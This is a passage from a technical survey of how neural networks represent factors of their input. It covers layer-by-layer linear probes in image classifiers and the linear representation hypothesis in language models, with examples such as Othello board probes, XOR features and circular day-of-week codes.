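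Separate parts also reduce the number of features that a softmax layer needs. If the parts of the output are independent given the input, the log-probability of a token is the sum of the log-probabilities of its parts. Arnal, Berenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Hidden Factorial Structure*, proved that a softmax layer can then give exact probabilities with at most

Σ_j min(n_j, q_j)

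features, where q_j is the number of values that part j can take, and n_j is the number of combinations of input factors that influence it. For Shai and colleagues' independent processes, this is at most 3 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 17 features for 432 tokens.

Arnal and colleagues also worked out when such structure lets a network handle unseen combinations. If every input has its own learned vector, a new input keeps its random starting vector, so the network can only guess. If the vector is instead a sum of one vector per factor value, the network can succeed, provided its training included every set of factor values that jointly determines a part of the output. A network that outputs colour and type separately could therefore handle its first green truck after training on green cars and red trucks. For the XOR classes, colour and type jointly determine the class, so the network would need to have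 been trained on green trucks.

### From small worlds to natural data

About a million photographs cover every combination of the seven factors in MPI3D-Real. Twenty factors with ten values each would have 10²⁰ combinations, so any real collection would miss nearly all of them, and the missing ones would not be a random selection. Träuble and colleagues study one simple departure from full coverage, mostly a linear correlation between two factors, and leave open whether their findings extend to high-resolution images.

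The choice of labels also affects the results. dSprites records position as horizontal and vertical coordinates. If its designers had recorded distance and angle from the centre instead, features that are linear in the current labels would count as nonlinear, even though the images and the network would be the same. A photograph of a street has no agreed coordinates, and the number of objects varies between photographs, so even the number of factors is unclear.

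The same problem limits what one can conclude about language models. Shai and colleagues argue that large models must be under greater pressure to represent the parts of their world separately, since the number of dimensions needed to track the parts jointly grows exponentially with the number of parts. This is plausible, but their test required knowing the parts in advance. For ordinary text, nobody knows what the parts are, so nobody can compute how many dimensions a separate representation should occupy.

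## Layer-by-layer measurements in image networks

Most image datasets label the object each photograph shows but leave most other factors, such as position, pose and lighting, unlabelled. Researchers can use the object labels to train a linear readout at every layer of a network and check whether the label becomes easier to predict in deeper layers. These measurements test whether depth makes object classes linearly separable. Researchers need separate experiments to find out what happens to the other factors.

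### Two learned layers

Bengio and colleagues made such a measurement in the 2012 paper that stated their hypothesis about depth and disentangling. They used a contractive autoencoder and a deep belief network, which both learn one layer at a time without labels. They then trained a linear classifier on the pixels together with the learned features, and counted its errors on new images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and faces.

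| Input to the linear classifier | Error on digits | Error on faces |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels only | 8.34% | 33.5% ± 2.1 |
| Pixels and one autoencoder layer | 1.97% | 25.4% ± 2.5 |
| Pixels and two autoencoder layers | 1.73% | 24.8% ± 2.5 |
| Pixels and one belief-network layer | 1.62% | 26.9% ± 1.6 |
| Pixels and two belief-network layers | 1.33% | 26.5% ± 1.9 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the first layer. The autoencoder's second layer corrected about 24 more of MNIST's 10,000 test digits, and on faces its gain was well within the error bars. The classifier received the pixels and the learned layers together, so it could ignore unhelpful features. The digit results therefore show that the second layer added useful features, but not that they are more separable than the first layer's.

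In the paper's main experiments, Bengio and colleagues generated images. They averaged the features of two faces and converted the result back into an image. Averaging the pixels could produce a face with two overlapping mouths, while averaging the second layer's features gave a plausible face with one mouth. They also generated images by making random changes at a chosen layer, and scored how well these images matched real ones. For the autoencoder trained on faces, the score (a log-likelihood) rose from 592 at the first layer to 2,110 at the second.

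They took these results as signs of disentangling but did not measure any factor directly. The averaging test also cannot distinguish disentangled features from linearly mixed ones. If a matrix A mixes the features, the midpoint between Ah₁ and Ah₂ is A times the midpoint between h₁ and h₂, so it corresponds to the same image.

### A probe at every layer

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, measured much deeper networks trained on labeled data. They trained a separate linear probe at each of many layers to predict the same classes as the network. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they probed the output of all 16 blocks. Each block's output consists of channels, and a channel holds the response of one learned filter at every position in the image. To keep the probes small, they averaged each channel over all positions.

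| Channels | Probe error on new images, block by block |
|---|---|
| 256 | 94%, 89%, 88% |
| 512 | 87%, 82%, 79%, 76% |
| 1,024 | 77%, 69%, 67%, 62%, 57%, 51% |
| 2,048 | 41%, 39%, 31% |

The error fell at every block except one, where it rose by a single point. Some of this decline could come from the growing number of channels, since a probe with more features has more weights. But the error also fell steadily among blocks with equal numbers of channels, so the number of channels cannot explain all of the decline. The averaging probably exaggerates the trend, because it discards the positions of edges and textures, which early layers depend on most. The probe at the input had an error of 99 percent, but it had only three numbers per photograph to work with if Alain and Bengio averaged the pixels in the same way.

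Alain and Bengio point out that this steady improvement is a by-product of training, because the loss directly requires linear separability only at the last layer.

The rise is consistent with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. It implies that if each layer computes its features from the layer before, no layer can contain more information about the input or the label than its predecessor. But a linear readout can use only information in a suitable form, so its accuracy can rise even when a layer loses information. In the vehicle example, colour c and type t fully determine the XOR classes, but a linear readout of them fails. A layer that keeps only c + t − 2ct contains less information, yet a linear readout of it is perfect.

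Even untrained layers can make classes easier to separate. In a small MNIST network with random weights, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 8 percent at the input to 2 percent at later layers, with most of the drop at the first ReLU. After training, the error fell at almost every layer. A fair test of what a network has learned therefore compares its layers with those of an untrained network, as well as with the pixels.

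### Separating every training image

Wei and colleagues made that comparison in 2026 with a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them with attention. They trained it on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Each of the network's 12 blocks contains a linear expansion followed by the GELU activation function. At each of these steps, the researchers searched for hyperplanes that separate all 500 training images of one class from all the others.

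Before training, they found no such hyperplane for any class at the input to the first block's activation function, but they found one for about 65 of the 200 classes at its output. After 20 passes through the training data, they found one for 6 classes at the input and 177 at the output. From the third block onwards, 177 classes were separable at both the input and the output. The search can miss hyperplanes, so the other 23 classes may be separable too.

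The large gain came at the first activation function, which fits the proof that an invertible linear step cannot change separability. Separation of the training images was nearly complete after one block of this network, so it is a limited measure of what later layers contribute. In ResNet-50, the probe error on new images was still falling at the last block. The networks and datasets differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but accuracy on new images is the better measure.

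### A constant rate of separation

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, found a regular pattern in how tightly each layer groups the training examples by class. They used a quantity called separation fuzziness:

D = Tr(SS_w SS_b⁺)

The matrix SS_w measures how much examples vary around their class means, and SS_b measures how much the class means vary around the overall mean. The superscript + denotes an inverse taken only in the directions where the class means differ, and Tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. D is small when examples of the same class are close together relative to the distances between classes.

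In trained networks, D shrinks by roughly the same factor ρ at every layer, so that after l layers

D_l ≈ ρˡ D_0

He and Su trained networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers to classify Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. The logarithm of D fell almost exactly in a straight line with depth, with correlations between −0.997 and −1.000. In one 20-layer network ρ was 0.818, so D halved about every three and a half layers and ended near 2 percent of its starting value. They also found this pattern in convolutional networks and, when they measured block by block, in residual networks.

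The pattern develops gradually during training. In an untrained network, D can grow with depth. Early in training, the lower layers reduce D fastest, and the upper layers catch up later. In a 20-layer network, the straight line began to appear after about 100 passes through the data.

Fuzziness differs from linear separability, however. In the earlier example, two equally common classes have two Gaussian features, and only the first feature's mean differs between the classes. The fuzziness is 4 whether the features are uncorrelated within each class or have a correlation of 0.9, but the best linear readout is right 69 percent of the time without the correlation and 87 percent of the time with it. An invertible linear map that removes the correlation lowers the fuzziness from 4 to 0.76 but leaves the best readout's accuracy at 87 percent.

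A layer can therefore follow the law without making the classes easier for a linear readout to separate. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) supports the law by proving that, in networks without activation functions, the spread within classes shrinks at a geometric rate from layer to layer. Every layer of such a network is linear, so none can improve linear separability.

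The constant rate also depends on how the network is trained. *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) compares the layers to blocks connected by springs, with friction representing nonlinearity and vibration representing randomness in training. When nonlinearity is strong and there is little randomness, for example because of a low learning rate or large batches, more of the class separation happens in the deeper layers. Extra depth does not always help. He and Su's 20-layer networks ended with higher fuzziness than their 8-layer ones, and the best depth was 6 layers for MNIST, 10 for Fashion-MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10.

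### Layers that only compress

In some image classifiers, a linear probe is nearly as accurate as the full network well before the last layer. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers and identified the first layer where a linear probe reached 95 percent of the network's final accuracy. On CIFAR-10, this was layer 4 of 13 in a fully connected network, layer 7 of 19 in the convolutional network VGG-19, and layer 20 of 34 in the residual network ResNet-34. They call the remaining layers the tunnel.

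Inside the tunnel, probe accuracy barely changed, but the features came to vary noticeably in only about ten directions, matching the number of classes. In VGG-19, examples of each class moved towards their class mean while the means moved apart, much as in neural collapse. This is compatible with He and Su's law, since the fuzziness of the training data can keep falling after the accuracy of a linear readout has little room to improve.

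The compression made the later layers less useful for other tasks. Masarczyk and colleagues trained new probes on networks already trained on CIFAR-10, to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. In most experiments, probe accuracy peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and fell from there to the output. In another experiment, they trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. A new classifier for the first five reached 74.4 percent accuracy using features from the tunnel's entrance, but only 56.1 percent using those from its end.

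Adding layers to the fully connected network only made the tunnel longer, because probe accuracy still leveled off at the fourth layer. Shorter networks trained from scratch did about as well as deep ones, as long as they had at least as many layers as the original needed before its tunnel. However, resetting a trained network's tunnel layers to their random starting weights badly damaged its accuracy, since even layers that add nothing must learn to pass on the useful features.

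The tunnel's length depends strongly on the task. In general, more classes meant a shorter tunnel, and on CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 reached the plateau only after 29 of its 34 layers. Image size also affects the length. Masarczyk and colleagues used only 32-by-32-pixel images, but *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) trained two identical 17-layer networks on the same images at different resolutions. The tunnel covered layers 9 to 16 at 32 by 32 pixels but only layers 13 to 16 at 224 by 224. These findings help explain why Alain and Bengio saw no plateau in ResNet-50, which had 1,000 classes and larger images.

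### Class separation and transfer

If compression removes information that other tasks need, networks that separate their classes more strongly should be worse starting points for new tasks. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, tested this by training ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine different losses, eight times each. They measured class separation in the last hidden layer as

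R² = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance overall)

where distance is one minus the cosine similarity of two feature vectors. R² equals 1 if all examples of a class point in the same direction, as they do after full neural collapse. They then trained a linear readout of each network's frozen features on eight other datasets. The table compares four of the losses, using car models as the new task.

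| Training loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation R² | Cars, linear readout | Cars, whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 77.0% | 0.35 | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.42 | 54.8% | 91.2% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 36.7% | 91.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 15.3% | 91.4% |

Across the losses, class separation had a rank correlation of −0.93 with average accuracy on the new tasks. The ordinary softmax loss gave the lowest ImageNet accuracy, the weakest class separation and the most useful features for other tasks.

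Losses may differ in many ways besides class separation, so an experiment that varies separation within a single loss is more convincing. The cosine softmax loss has a temperature setting that controls how strongly it separates the classes. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6 percent, but class separation (R²) rose from 0.56 to 0.77 and accuracy on cars fell from 45.1 to 25.7 percent.

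Strong class separation did help when the new task used the original classes. When Kornblith and colleagues discarded the final layer and relearned the ImageNet classes from 40,000 new images, the networks with stronger separation did best. The researchers describe these networks' features as overfitted to the training classes, but not to the training images.

The damage was confined to the upper part of the network. Different losses produced very similar features up to about block 13 of 16, which helps explain why the choice of loss hardly mattered once the whole network was retrained. Kornblith and colleagues note that larger datasets with more classes might reduce the trade-off.

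### Masked autoencoders

The classifiers above all ended in a linear layer, but a masked autoencoder learns without one. It hides most of an image, and an encoder network processes the visible patches. A decoder network fills in the missing pixels from the encoder's features. Because the decoder is nonlinear, training does not specifically favor features that make object classes linearly separable.

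Masked autoencoders do relatively poorly with linear probes but well after fine-tuning, in which training continues on labelled images with all the layers free to change. *Stare at What You See* (2022) collected ImageNet linear-probe results of 68.0 percent for a masked autoencoder and 76.7 and 78.2 percent for two contrastive methods, which learn to give similar features to different views of the same image. *Improving Masked Autoencoders by Learning Where to Mask* (2023) lists one model at 63.7 percent with a linear probe and 83.3 percent after fine-tuning. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) calls linear-probe and fine-tuning accuracy "largely uncorrelated".

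Fine-tuning can build new features from the pixels up, so its success does not prove that the frozen features already contained the classes in a nonlinear form. *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025) reports a tighter test on CIFAR-10, in which fine-tuning only the last transformer block came within 2 percent of the best accuracy. The layers below stayed frozen, so they must have contained most of the necessary information, and a single nonlinear block could make it linearly readable. In the same experiments, probe accuracy rose with more encoder layers and fewer decoder layers, possibly because a weaker decoder leaves more of the processing to the encoder.

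Saurez and colleagues found a similar result on modular division when they used a nonlinear output network. Both findings suggest that linear separability at the end of a network depends on the readout used in training, and that depth alone does not guarantee it.

### Different layers for different tasks

The output layer may not be the best place to read features, even when training compares them using a simple product of vectors. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with about 2 billion parameters to match images and videos with their captions. The network gives each image and each caption a single vector, and training makes the vectors of matching pairs point in similar directions.

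The network's output was excellent for matching and classification, but its best features for other tasks were in intermediate layers, and the best layer varied by task. Frozen features from some of these layers rivalled those of AIMv2, a strong network trained to produce captions, on tasks that combine images and language. Features from other layers rivalled those of DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions, on spatial tasks such as tracking objects and estimating depth. Captions seldom state exactly where things are in a scene, so training on them probably does little to keep spatial detail easy to read out from the last layers.

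Further training could bring these features to the output. For spatial tasks, Bolya and colleagues trained the network to reproduce its own intermediate features at the output and to match information from a separate model that outlines objects. The resulting network set a new record on COCO, a standard test of object detection. The drop in quality towards the output therefore came from the training task rather than from depth itself. Not all of these tests used linear readouts, so they are better evidence of which layers are useful than of which are linearly separable.

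### What happens to the other factors

Evidence from brains and networks suggests that a network trained only on object categories often retains some other properties of an image, although it could discard them all, as full neural collapse requires. In monkeys, linear readouts recover an object's position, size and pose more accurately from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, than from earlier areas. In a network trained to categorise objects, the top hidden layer likewise gave the best results for these properties, as well as for categories.

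Lindsey and Issa, in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, distinguish invariance from factorisation as ways to stop such properties from interfering with recognition. With factorisation, the features still change with a factor, but in directions separate from those of the other factors. Their factorisation score is the share of the variance caused by one factor that lies outside the main directions of variation caused by the others. If turning an object produces a variance of 5, and 4 of that lies outside those directions, the score is 0.8.

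Both factorisation and invariance increased from V4, an intermediate visual area in monkeys, to the inferior temporal cortex. To test whether factorisation matters, Lindsey and Issa altered the recorded data by rotating the average responses to 64 objects relative to the variation within each object. This kept the amount of variation between and within objects the same but made the two overlap more. Object identification became significantly less accurate, so invariance alone could not account for the original accuracy.

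They then tested various image networks, including some trained without labels. Starting with 100 scenes, they changed the object's pose, the background, the lighting or the camera's viewpoint, one at a time. Compared with an untrained ResNet-50, the last layers of the trained networks had consistently higher factorisation for all four factors. Invariance usually increased for background and lighting but decreased for pose and viewpoint. Pose and viewpoint therefore accounted for a larger share of the variation after training, whereas full collapse would have reduced their share.

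This is better evidence for the depth hypothesis than falling classification error, because it concerns factors other than the class. It still does not show that a linear readout can recover each factor's value. For example, as an object turns through 360 degrees, its features could trace a circle in a plane that no other factor affects. The factorisation score would be perfect, but no weighted sum of the features could give the angle in degrees.

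### Neurons, rotations and linear maps

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tested how content and style are arranged in the last hidden layer. Content means the objects in a scene and their layout, and style means the colours, textures and artistic rendering. They searched for a transformation that divides the features into a content part, a style part and a remainder. To guide the search, they used pairs of images showing the same scene in different styles or different scenes in the same style.

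Saha and colleagues allowed three kinds of transformation. Reordering the neurons works only if separate neurons handle content and style. A rotation can also work if content and style lie along perpendicular directions that run across many neurons. A general invertible linear map can work even if the directions are not perpendicular, though the researchers limited how strongly it could stretch the features.

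Each test image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. They looked up its 99 nearest neighbours in each part of the features. The style ratio compares how common same-style images were among the neighbours in the style part and in the content part. The content ratio is the equivalent for images with the same content. A ratio of 1 means that the two parts do not differ. The results for Swin-Base, a vision transformer, were:

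| Transformation | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Invertible linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Content and style were therefore mixed across neurons, but a linear map could largely separate them. This is closer to recovery up to a linear map than to strict disentangling. The last hidden layer also retained information about style, which is of little use for naming the object in a photograph.

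More flexible transformations can always fit the training pairs at least as well as less flexible ones, because rotations include reorderings and invertible maps include rotations. Saha and colleagues therefore tested on new images. But part of the invertible map's advantage over rotation may come from the use of nearest neighbours. A rotation leaves all distances in the full feature space unchanged, while an invertible map can change which images are closest by stretching some directions, and a linear readout would not need that stretching.

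The ordering held for several other families of image networks, including ConvNeXt, VGG and transformers trained without labels. The main exception was the ResNet family, where no transformation found a part of the features that retrieved style well. Saha and colleagues suggest that ResNets encode style in a less linear form. Another possible explanation is that ResNets discard more style information, and this test does not distinguish between the two.

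Retrieval also does not show whether a network uses the two parts separately. To test that, one would remove one part and check whether only the matching ability suffers. Saha and colleagues did this only for small recurrent networks trained on simple cognitive tasks. In networks with tanh activations, removing directions found by a rotation or a linear map impaired one task while sparing the other, but removing selected neurons did not. The separation therefore affected behaviour in those networks, even though no group of neurons was dedicated to either task.

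## Layer-by-layer measurements in language models

Language models are trained to predict the next token. Researchers usually fit linear probes to their layers to look for properties that weren't training labels, such as whether a review is positive or where a city is. The probes succeed so often that many researchers now treat linear structure as a general property of neural networks.

### The linear representation hypothesis

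The idea began with language models from 2013, whose word vectors had the parallel king–queen and man–woman differences that Jiang and colleagues later set out to explain. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues generalized the idea, writing that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of a layer's possible outputs. They use "feature" to mean a property of the input, which is closer to a factor than to an entry in the layer's vector. Researchers call this claim about directions the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, by Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), counted 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, up from two in 2022.

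The strong form of the hypothesis is that every property a network uses has its own direction, so a single counterexample refutes it. The weak form is that some properties do, which no counterexample can refute. Lee and colleagues' survey so recommends a narrower claim, that for a given model, layer, property and set of inputs, some linear readout recovers the property with an error below a stated limit. The set of inputs matters a great deal. GloVe, a widely used collection of word vectors, correctly answered 75 percent of analogy questions (such as "man is to king as woman is to what?") on one test and less than 30 percent on a larger one.

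### Superposition

The strong form seems to require more perpendicular directions than a layer has. A layer with d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents far more than a few thousand properties. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks use superposition, storing more properties than the layer has dimensions as overlapping directions that are rarely active together.

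Suppose each property k has a vector v_k of length 1, and the layer's output h is the sum of the vectors of the active properties. A readout for property j computes

v_j·h = (1 if j is active, otherwise 0) + Σ v_j·v_k

where the sum covers the other active properties and acts as noise. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√d, or 1/64 in a layer with 4,096 dimensions. If 20 other properties are active, the noise is typically √20/64, or about 0.07. A readout with a threshold of one half will then almost never make a mistake, even if the layer stores a million properties. With 1,000 others active the noise is about 0.49, and the readout often fails.

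The main limit on a linear readout is therefore how many properties are active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes storing properties as directions from reading them linearly, and concludes that a layer can do both for exponentially many properties. Linear readout fails more easily in small layers, as Zhou and Klindt's simulation with eight features showed.

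Researchers find such directions without labels by using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's output as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. According to the survey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) used one to find a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When they strengthened that direction, the model's answers shifted to the subject of the bridge.

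### Two descriptions of an Othello board

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without any description of the board. Nonlinear probes could recover the state of the board from the network's layers, but linear probes did poorly.

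Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but labelled each disc as belonging to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours") rather than as black or white. They measured accuracy at eight successive points in the network, six of which are in the table.

| Probe | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 7th | 8th |
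|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2% | 74.8% | 74.9% | 75.0% | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Nonlinear: black, white or empty | 63.4% | 88.6% | 93.3% | 97.5% | 98.7% | 98.3% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 90.9% | 94.8% | 97.2% | 99.0% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

Linear probes on an untrained network scored between 34 and 37 percent. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports figures for "mine or yours" that rise from 90.8 to 99.5 percent.

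The colour probe fails because a linear readout can't compute XOR, just as no line separates red cars and green trucks from green cars and red trucks. Let b be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let p be 1 when Black is the current player and −1 when White is. A disc is "mine" when m = b·p equals 1, so its colour is b = m·p. If the layer holds m and p as directions, the probe would have to compute their XOR to recover colour. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 73 percent of the time over a whole game, close to what the colour probes achieved.

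Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network uses these directions. They added the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the layers' outputs to flip a disc, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly lower than the 0.12 from Li and colleagues' more complex editing method.

Whether a network represents a factor linearly therefore depends on how the researcher defines the factor. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose value is the squared distance between two objects. It represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and Newton's law of gravity uses squared distance. This freedom can also make the hypothesis untestable, because researchers can usually redefine a factor until a linear probe works. The Othello result avoids that problem because the new definition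 also let researchers control the network's moves.

### Pairs that often occur together

A property can have a direction without being linearly related to other properties. To test for a linear relation, let s be the vector for a subject, such as "France", at a middle layer, and o the vector for the matching object, "Paris", at the last layer. The relation "capital of" is linear if a single matrix W and constant b give

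o ≈ Ws + b

for all the countries. This comes close to the older claim in *Representation Learning* about simple factor dependencies.

The survey by Lee and colleagues describes two studies that fitted such maps. Hernandez and colleagues (2024) found that the maps work for countries and capitals but not for companies and their chief executives, although the models had learned both relations well. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), Merullo and colleagues found that linear relations in GPT-J and OLMo 7B, two open language models, tended to appear only when the subject and object often occurred together in the training text.

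A language model can therefore store a fact in a form other than a linear relation. How often people write about a pair seems to matter as much as how simple the relation is, which the textbook argument does not predict. But the evidence is correlational, and frequent pairs may differ from rare ones in other ways. For example, there are only about 200 countries, and their capitals rarely change, while companies are numerous and replace their chief executives every few years.

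### Days on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search for properties that need more than one direction to represent. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the vectors for the days of the week lay on a circle, and so did the vectors for the months.

If day k sits at the angle 2πk/7, its coordinates are cos(2πk/7) and sin(2πk/7). No single direction can give the day's number, because the last day has to lie next to the first. A linear readout can pick out any one day, as it could any of the 97 answers on Saurez and colleagues' circle. It can produce 44 of the 128 possible labelings of the seven days, according to Cover's formula, which is exact for points on a circle. It can separate any run of consecutive days, such as the weekend, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest.

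The circle suits calendar arithmetic, because moving ahead by n days means turning through the angle φ = 2πn/7:

cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ

For a fixed n, this is a linear map. If n varies, the network has to multiply coordinates of the day by coordinates of the number. Engels and colleagues concluded from interventions that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles for such questions. However, Feucht and colleagues (2026), cited in *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026), later found that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

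Engels and colleagues also reported that the circle follows continuous time, so that a late hour on Monday moves the vector towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. Naming a clock time turned a day's vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" turned it about as far. Pushing the vector halfway to the next day changed the train time that the model predicted by about a minute at most. Pushes of the same size outside the plane of the circle, towards "early" or "late", changed it by one to two hours.

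Day and clock time therefore occupy nearly perpendicular parts of the layer, and the circle of days behaves like seven separate categories. Linear readouts handle categories well, so the circle is a weaker counterexample than it first appeared. Gupta and colleagues caution that days are inherently discrete, so a continuous property such as colour might behave differently.

### Position stored as magnitude

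Gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time, provide a more serious counterexample. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs to memorise a sequence and repeat it. The smallest networks gave each position its own scale instead of its own direction. They call this an onion, because the tokens sit in layers of different size and any direction cuts through several of them.

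A one-dimensional example shows why a linear readout can fail. Suppose two tokens, s₁ and s₂, are each 1 or −1 and are stored as h = s₁ + s₂/2. The sign of h gives s₁. But s₂ is 1 when h is −0.5 or 1.5, and −1 when h is −1.5 or 0.5. These values alternate along the line, so no single threshold separates them. A network can recover s₂ by first working out s₁ and subtracting it from h.

Networks with 48 or 64 units always used onion representations. Those with 128 or more stored each position in its own linear subspace, although Csordás and colleagues found that these networks were also compatible with onion-based mechanisms. Having too few units thus seems to be one reason networks learn nonlinear codes, much as in Zhou and Klindt's proof about layers with too few features. The type of network may also matter. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), linear probes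 for the token at each position were nearly perfect in simple recurrent networks but less accurate at some positions in GRUs and LSTMs.

### Exclusive-or combinations

Some linear probes succeed where the hypothesis gives no reason to expect it. The AI researcher Rohin Shah had suggested that if a language model represents two properties linearly, it will also represent their XOR linearly, even when the XOR has no obvious use. Marks (2024) set out to refute this claim in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, but the experiments supported it. The Othello network is an exception, since linear probes could not recover disc colour from it.

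The result is surprising because a linear readout of an XOR needs a third direction, as in the vehicle example. N properties have close to 2^N XORs that combine two or more of them, or about 10³⁰ for 100 properties. Superposition would not represent them all, because it works only for properties that are rarely active, and an XOR of many properties tends to be true about half the time.

If arbitrary XORs also have directions, a property can have a direction without being one of the basic properties the network works with. Probes also become harder to trust. For example, a colour probe trained only on trucks might follow the direction for "green or a car, but not both" instead of the one for "green", because both descriptions pick out the same trucks. Among cars the two descriptions are opposites, so that probe would get every car's colour wrong.

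One reply is that the XORs appear by accident. If a and b are 0 or 1, a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) is active only when both hold, and then

a XOR b = a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1)

so a network that detects the conjunction, for whatever purpose, makes the XOR linearly readable at no extra cost. No neuron has to do this cleanly. A probe with thousands of weights can add up faint signals from many neurons that each respond a little to the combination. On this view the network spends no capacity on XORs as such. Another suggestion is that it runs a general process that combines properties in pairs, but then one has to explain why it would not go on to combine the combinations.

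Another reply is that the layer's output varies more along the basic directions, so a probe will normally find them first. This happened in the earlier example with a product feature of size m, where the colour readout carried over from cars to trucks as long as m was less than 1. Marks objected that nobody had explained why the output should vary more along the basic directions.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, offer a partial explanation. In terms of the vehicles, they compare the direction from red to green among trucks with the same direction among cars, and call the cosine of the angle between them α. If ν is the strength of the XOR component divided by that of the colour component, then, under a symmetry assumption, α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). For a network with one hidden layer and no activation function, they proved that training ends at

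α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

where ν_x is the ratio in the inputs and ν_y the ratio in the targets. With ν_x = 0.5 and ν_y = 0.02, α rises from 0.33 in the inputs to 0.82 in the hidden layer. The XOR component shrinks, but it vanishes only if the inputs or the targets contain none of it. Separate labels for colour and type contain none. In next-token prediction ν_y can be substantial, because each target is a random draw from the tokens that could have followed.

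Yang and colleagues also proved that two common types of activation function never raise a positive α and generally lower it. They checked this in Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model from Google, by replacing one activation function with a step that leaves its input unchanged. The value of α rose for all 18 word relations they tested, such as English to Spanish, so activation functions seem to add combinations of this kind. But probes became only about one percentage point more accurate on average.

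### Where in the network linear structure is clearest

The proofs about softmax training apply to the last layer. The survey by Lee and colleagues reports that experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in earlier layers, and lists explaining this as an open problem. For example, probes for sentiment and political leaning work best in middle layers. A study of six properties, including truthfulness and sycophancy, found layer 15 of 28 best for both probing and steering. Most of the nonlinear codes in the survey's table, such as spirals for numbers, came from last layers.

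Not all of this evidence shows a decline after the middle. The survey counts the Othello probes among its examples, but their accuracy fell only 0.1 points from its peak to the last measurement. Probes for the locations of places and the dates of events level off about halfway through the network rather than getting worse.

The best layer also depends on the property. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) reports that the separation between time horizons peaks 19 to 33 percent of the way through the network and then declines, in every model tested. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that the best layers for detecting hallucination are 40 to 90 percent of the way through. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), truthfulness was clearest in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, while toxicity and sentiment were clearest in later layers.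 The sentiment finding conflicts with the earlier results.

The limits on what a linear readout of the last layer can compute explain part of the puzzle. The log-odds between any two next tokens are a weighted sum of the last layer's features. With tens of thousands of tokens, the weight vectors normally span every dimension, so the features are also weighted sums of the log-odds. Any linear readout of the last layer is therefore a weighted sum of next-token log-odds, and it can recover the politeness of a text only if some fixed weighted sum of those log-odds tracks politeness. The theorems guarantee linear structure for whatever determines the next token, but the model may have computed much else about the text by the last layer.

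This agrees with the results from image networks, where the last layers worked best for the training task and less well for other tasks. It also agrees with *Where meaning lives* (2026), where the last layer was rarely the best place for linear probes of word meaning. The last layer may still contain the information in a less accessible form.

### Compression in the middle layers

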